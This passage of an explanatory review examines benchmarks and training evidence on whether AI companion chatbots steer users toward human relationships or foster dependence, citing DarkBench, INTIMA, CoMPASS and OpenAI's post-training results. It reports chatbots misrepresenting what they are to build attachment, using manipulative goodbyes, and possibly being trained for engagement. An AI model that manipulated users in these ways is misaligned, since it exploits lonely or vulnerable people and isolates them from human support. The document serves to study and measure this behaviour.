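*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is one of several benchmarks that measure related behavior. It tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke manipulative behavior. One of its six categories is called "user retention", but it measures whether the chatbot tries to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. Three of the tested models judged the replies and found this behavior in 77% of cases on average, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. A chatbot could be friendly in this sense and still suggest that the user call a sister, so the figure is weak evidence about referrals. All the models are also now old.

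*INTIMA* comes closer, because its 368 prompts imitate users who are attached to a chatbot, and one of its labels is "redirect to human". The opposite label, "isolation", applies when a reply presents the chatbot as better than people. Isolation was the rarest of the companionship-reinforcing traits in all four models tested. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely than the other models to point users toward human connections when they expressed love or friendship, but it set fewer boundaries than o3-mini or Phi-4 when they described loneliness, grief or mental health problems. A single score for how readily a model refers people would not show this difference.

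Newer tests use longer conversations or stricter definitions. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who become more attached to a chatbot over as many as 12 turns. They ran 800 conversations with eight models and scored, among other things, whether each reply accepted the chatbot as a substitute for people. According to their main judge model, six of the eight models reinforced attachment significantly more when the user escalated in every way at once than in ordinary conversations.

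These scores are uncertain. A second judge model reached the opposite conclusion in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. The two judges agreed on the ranking of the eight models, but their scores for social substitution had a correlation of only 0.49. The team's own rule would have excluded this signal if the correlation had been that low in the pilot study.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) has a category for encouraging human relationships. Its judge looks for replies that present the chatbot as a replacement for people, approve of withdrawal, or always take the user's side in conflicts. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) likewise checks whether a chatbot undermines other relationships or asks the user to come back. Reply B in the breakup example would probably pass both tests, because it omits the call to the sister without discouraging it. A model could therefore stop making most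 of its everyday referrals without scoring worse.

The suicide audit by Nepal and colleagues counted referrals and compared consecutive versions of five chatbots. In all five, the newer version stopped referring users to help after fewer refusals. In the two OpenAI lines, the average number it took fell by about half. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, with a correlation of −0.80.

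One would expect this pattern if companies were training chatbots to keep users, but also if they were training them to respect a clear "no" or to stop repeating hotline numbers that users find cold. Nepal and colleagues write that their data can't show why it happened.

### Why the behavior doesn't reveal its cause

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether optimization, developers' prompts or fine-tuning produced tactics such as a companion chatbot answering a goodbye with "You're leaving already?" Training may have rewarded replies that keep people writing, or developers may have instructed the model to play a jealous girlfriend. The model may also be imitating novels and chat logs in which people say such things when a friend leaves. Or raters may have found the line charming, without anyone measuring whether users stayed.

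Differences between companies don't establish whether training causes manipulative goodbyes. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none, which suggests that a company's aims matter. But Flourish offers a single supportive companion, while PolyBuzz offers millions of characters, so their instructions probably differ as much as their training. Chai's results are even harder to explain by engagement training alone. Its researchers published a method for choosing replies that keep users writing, yet its app had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that had any.

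Singh and colleagues found that models from the same company behaved more alike than models from different companies, and suggest that choices such as post-training (the stages after the initial training on text) matter more than size. That is plausible, but models from one company also share training text, which could also explain the similarity. User-retention scores in DarkBench are less consistent within a company, with Claude models ranging from 41% to 84%. INTIMA concludes that companionship behavior emerges from instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, but it didn't test the same models before that stage, so it can't show what instruction tuning added.

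Nepal and colleagues ran every chatbot without a system prompt, the hidden instructions that an app gives its model, so the differences they found don't come from such instructions. The differences could come from any stage of training, and the apps that people use may behave differently.

Separating the causes requires changing one thing at a time. Suppose a company gives the same 1,000 everyday conversations to four versions of a chatbot and counts referrals. These figures are invented:

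| Version | Instructions | Referral rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | Plain | 40% |
| Trained on ratings | Plain | 70% |
| Trained on ratings and return visits | Plain | 55% |
| Trained on ratings and return visits | Companion character | 20% |

Here the raters' tastes raise the referral rate by 30 percentage points, the reward for return visits lowers it by 15, and the character instructions lower it by 35. An outsider who saw only the last version might attribute the whole shortage of referrals to the reward for return visits, even though the instructions had a larger effect. The company would also have to repeat each kind of training several times, because results can differ by chance between runs.

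Outsiders can do part of this. They can test an open model with and without character instructions, and they can compare versions from before and after preference training, which some developers release. But only someone who can train the model with and without a retention signal can isolate that signal's effect. Steering vectors like those of Kirk and colleagues show how a trait affects users while the instructions stay the same, but not how a commercial model came to have the trait.

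### Training that rewards referrals

Developers can also train a chatbot to refer people more often. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, that was meant to guide people toward real-world support. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated replies from different models or advised on the approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behavior and used them in post-training. The desired behavior includes encouraging users who rely on ChatGPT emotionally to have contact with other people.

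The table shows the share of replies that OpenAI's automated graders judged to meet its standards in deliberately difficult test conversations. It also shows how much the rate of undesired replies fell relative to the older GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians, and relative to the August version of GPT-5 in real use, as estimated by OpenAI.

| Topic | August version, October version | Undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o | Undesired replies in real use, compared with August |
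|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50%, 97% | −42% | −80% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77%, 91% | −52% | −65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27%, 92% | −39% | −65% |

These figures measure compliance with OpenAI's guides, not the referral rate, because a reply can also fail for other reasons, such as confirming a delusion. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71 to 77% of cases. Still, the jump from 50% to 97% between two versions of one model is the best public before-and-after evidence that developers can train this kind of behavior. The clinicians judged replies, so the evaluation didn't require knowing whether users came back.

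In the breakup example, if clinicians rated the referral 0.80 and reply B 0.50, the expected update toward the referral would rise from 0.01 to 0.075. If the company also rewarded return visits, and the referral still led to four fewer sessions, the reward per session would have to exceed 0.075, rather than 0.01, to reverse the update.

The company may also lose little usage. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If each of them had 6 later sessions instead of 10, and everyone else had 10, total sessions would fall by 0.06%. The loss could be larger if these people use ChatGPT much more than others.

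OpenAI's published example of a good reply also keeps the conversation going. A user says that talking to an AI is better than talking to real people. The model replies that it wants to add to what people give the user, not replace them, and that it is available anytime. It then asks what makes these conversations feel easier. This resembles reply C, which suggests talking to the sister and then asks a question, so OpenAI's example could score well both with a clinician and on a reward for further messages.

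In November 2025, with GPT-5.1, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health to its standard tests before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes post-training for users under 18, meant to keep the model from presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships and to have it encourage teenagers who seem to need support to contact parents, teachers, counselors or other trusted people. The model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol's score for emotional reliance among teenagers, although the largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for minors switched on, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training.

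Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Nepal and colleagues point out that current laws don't specify how a chatbot should respond when the user refuses. Of the 8,818 replies in their audit that urged a user to seek help after a refusal, only 2% asked what was making it hard to seek help. Clinicians could grade those replies too, and reward a chatbot for finding out why someone doesn't want to call.
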